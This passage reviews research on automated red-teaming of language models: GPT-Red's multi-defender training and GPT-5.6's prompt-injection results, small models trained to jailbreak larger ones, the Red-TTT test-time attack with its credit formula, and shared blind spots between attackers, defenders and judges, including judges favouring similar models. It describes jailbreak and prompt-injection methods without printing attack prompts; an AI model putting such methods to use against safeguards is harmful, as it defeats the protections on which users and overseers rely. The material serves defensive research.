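In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that a varied group of defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses, as in the nine-defender transfer test. When they trained only the attacker, it learned mainly to beat the defender it trained against and did worse against others.

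A model that trains only against itself faces one opponent at a time, but that opponent keeps changing. This may be why Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied while those of an attacker facing a fixed defender did not. In GPT-Red's training, later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

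#### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. In one test, Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack the finished model in the competition's scenarios, which they had kept out of the model's training. The attack success rate was below 4%, lower than for any earlier model they tested. They had turned off the safeguards outside the model, so attacks on the full product should succeed less often.

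This result depends on GPT-Red's skill as an attacker. The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with a different style might do better. Reassuringly, when Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks people had written for the competition, none worked on GPT-5.6 once a grading error was corrected. But those people had not been able to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

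Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests. They had trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and one type of task. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

GPT-Red's success is only indirect evidence about how well a model could learn to jailbreak itself, because it mainly concerns prompt injection. GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks that seek disallowed help, but fewer of them, and the robustness results for GPT-5.6 are about prompt injection. The two kinds of attack require different knowledge. In a prompt injection, the planted instruction can be something the model would readily do for its user, such as sending a file, so the attacker has to make it seem legitimate. Knowing when the target refuses harmful requests would be of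 little use then.

### Small attackers against larger targets

An attacker can also learn to jailbreak a target without starting as a copy of it. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to attack two larger models, Gemma 4 (31 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained each attacker on 8 harmful requests and then tested it on 39 new ones.

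Training an attacker directly against a well-defended target is difficult. If the target refuses nearly every early prompt, the rewards are all zero and don't show which prompts were better. Burzyński and colleagues compared direct training with two alternatives that use a copy of the target modified to refuse less. The curriculum method starts with this copy and gradually restores the original, while PRBO uses the copy to estimate how close a prompt is to working on the original.

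The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt on the new requests, over three training runs:

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |

A small model that shared no weights with its target often succeeded in a single attempt, even on requests it had not trained on. A small model trained to attack may therefore do far better than the capability-gap curve suggests, although parameter count is only a rough guide to capability. GPT-OSS also judged all the tests, including those in which it was the target.

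A copy of the target was clearly valuable for attacking Gemma, where two of the three direct training runs had essentially no success. But the attacker didn't need to have the same weights as the copy. It practiced against the copy and learned from its responses. Anyone with an open model's weights can make such a copy, but an outsider attacking a closed model can't.

### Learning about a target during the attack

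GPT-Red and the attackers from Burzyński and colleagues did most of their learning before the test. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the attacker's weights during the attack. The attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, gets 120 tries at each harmful request, divided into rounds. After each round, the method scores the target's replies and adjusts a small set of added weights so that the attacker is more likely to write prompts like the best ones. It resets these weights for every new request and target.

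An attack needs only one success, so Red-TTT gives most credit to the best prompts. If *rᵢ* is the score of prompt *i* and there are *n* prompts, the credit is

*Aᵢ* = exp(*βrᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*βrⱼ*) − 1/*n*

Positive credit makes a prompt more likely, and negative credit makes it less likely. Suppose five prompts score 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, and *β* is 1. The best prompt gets a credit of 0.53, and the other four all get negative credit. The two prompts that scored 1 would have received zero credit if scores were compared with their average, which is 1. Raising *β* in later rounds makes the model learn even more from the best prompts.

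Hu and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on four targets, from Llama-3-8B to the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Updating the attacker's weights instead of freezing them raised the average success rate over 120 tries from 55.9% to 72.4%. The gain was between 9 and 23 percentage points for every combination of version and target.

Red-TTT also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests that the frozen attacker had missed. Some of these successes could be luck, because the frozen attacker would probably have solved a few of those requests with another 120 tries. But luck is a poor explanation for the one combination that Hu and colleagues studied further, where the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many tries to match Red-TTT.

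Red-TTT seems quite sensitive to its design. In that same combination, it reached 66%, but several changes, each made alone, lowered this to between 46% and 50%, about the same as the frozen attacker's 49%. One was basing credit on the average score. The method also needs an attacker whose weights can be changed and access to a judge that gives partial credit for near misses.

PAIR and TAP, which put feedback into the attacker's context without changing its weights, did much worse than simple repeated sampling in these tests. Wallace and colleagues had instead found that an attacker with feedback beat independent attempts. This may be because their attacker was a recent OpenAI model, which could probably make better use of a record of failed attempts than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

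Red-TTT gives a rough estimate of how many tries an outside attacker needs to learn about an unfamiliar target. Within 120 tries, even a small attacker can learn enough to improve its chances of success considerably.

### Attacks that neither side thinks of

There is also reason to expect a model to be a poor tester of itself. If it can't think of a certain kind of attack, it won't use that attack in self-play and won't learn to resist it. The attacker and defender could then both appear to improve while sharing a blind spot.

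Self-RedTeam gives a partial example. In training, the defender's rate of harmless replies to its own attacker settled near 100%. But X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a request over several messages, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests when Liu and colleagues tested it on three of the trained Qwen models. Shared weights may not be the cause, because the attacker could send only one message in each game, and a separate attacker under the same rule would also have missed these attacks.

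More general evidence comes from the mistakes models make on ordinary questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar these mistakes are. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

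For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance about 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

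Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and also found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying design. A separate attacker may therefore still share the target's blind spots, particularly if the same company developed both.

The judge can have the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A judge that resembles the defender might overlook the same replies that the defender fails to recognise as harmful.

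These studies measured answers to questions, and missing an attack may be a different kind of failure. An attacker doesn't have to know the right answer in advance, because it can find a new attack by chance and keep it if it works. Self-play can also move a model away from its usual behavior. Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of attacks under the original model, a score that is higher for text the model rates as less likely. The average was 24.7 for attacks from self-play, compared with 8.6 for those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Odd wording can raise perplexity too, but the self-play attacks also used a wider range of tactics.

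GPT-Red's results support varying the opponents, since an attacker that faces many defenders has to learn more than one way to succeed. But varying the defenders only changes which attacks get rewarded. If GPT-Red never tries a certain kind of attack, that attack can't be rewarded, and it won't appear in GPT-5.6's training or in the exercise that gave the rate below 4%. Adding human attackers, or attacker models from other developers, would address this more directly.

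Researchers could measure how much shared blind spots weaken a defender by training copies of it against different attackers: a copy of itself, an equally strong model from another developer, and a mixture of several models. They would then test all the defenders against new attacks from people and models not involved in the training. If the defender trained against its own copy resisted that copy well but did worst against the new attacks, the likely reason would be the weights it shared with its attacker.
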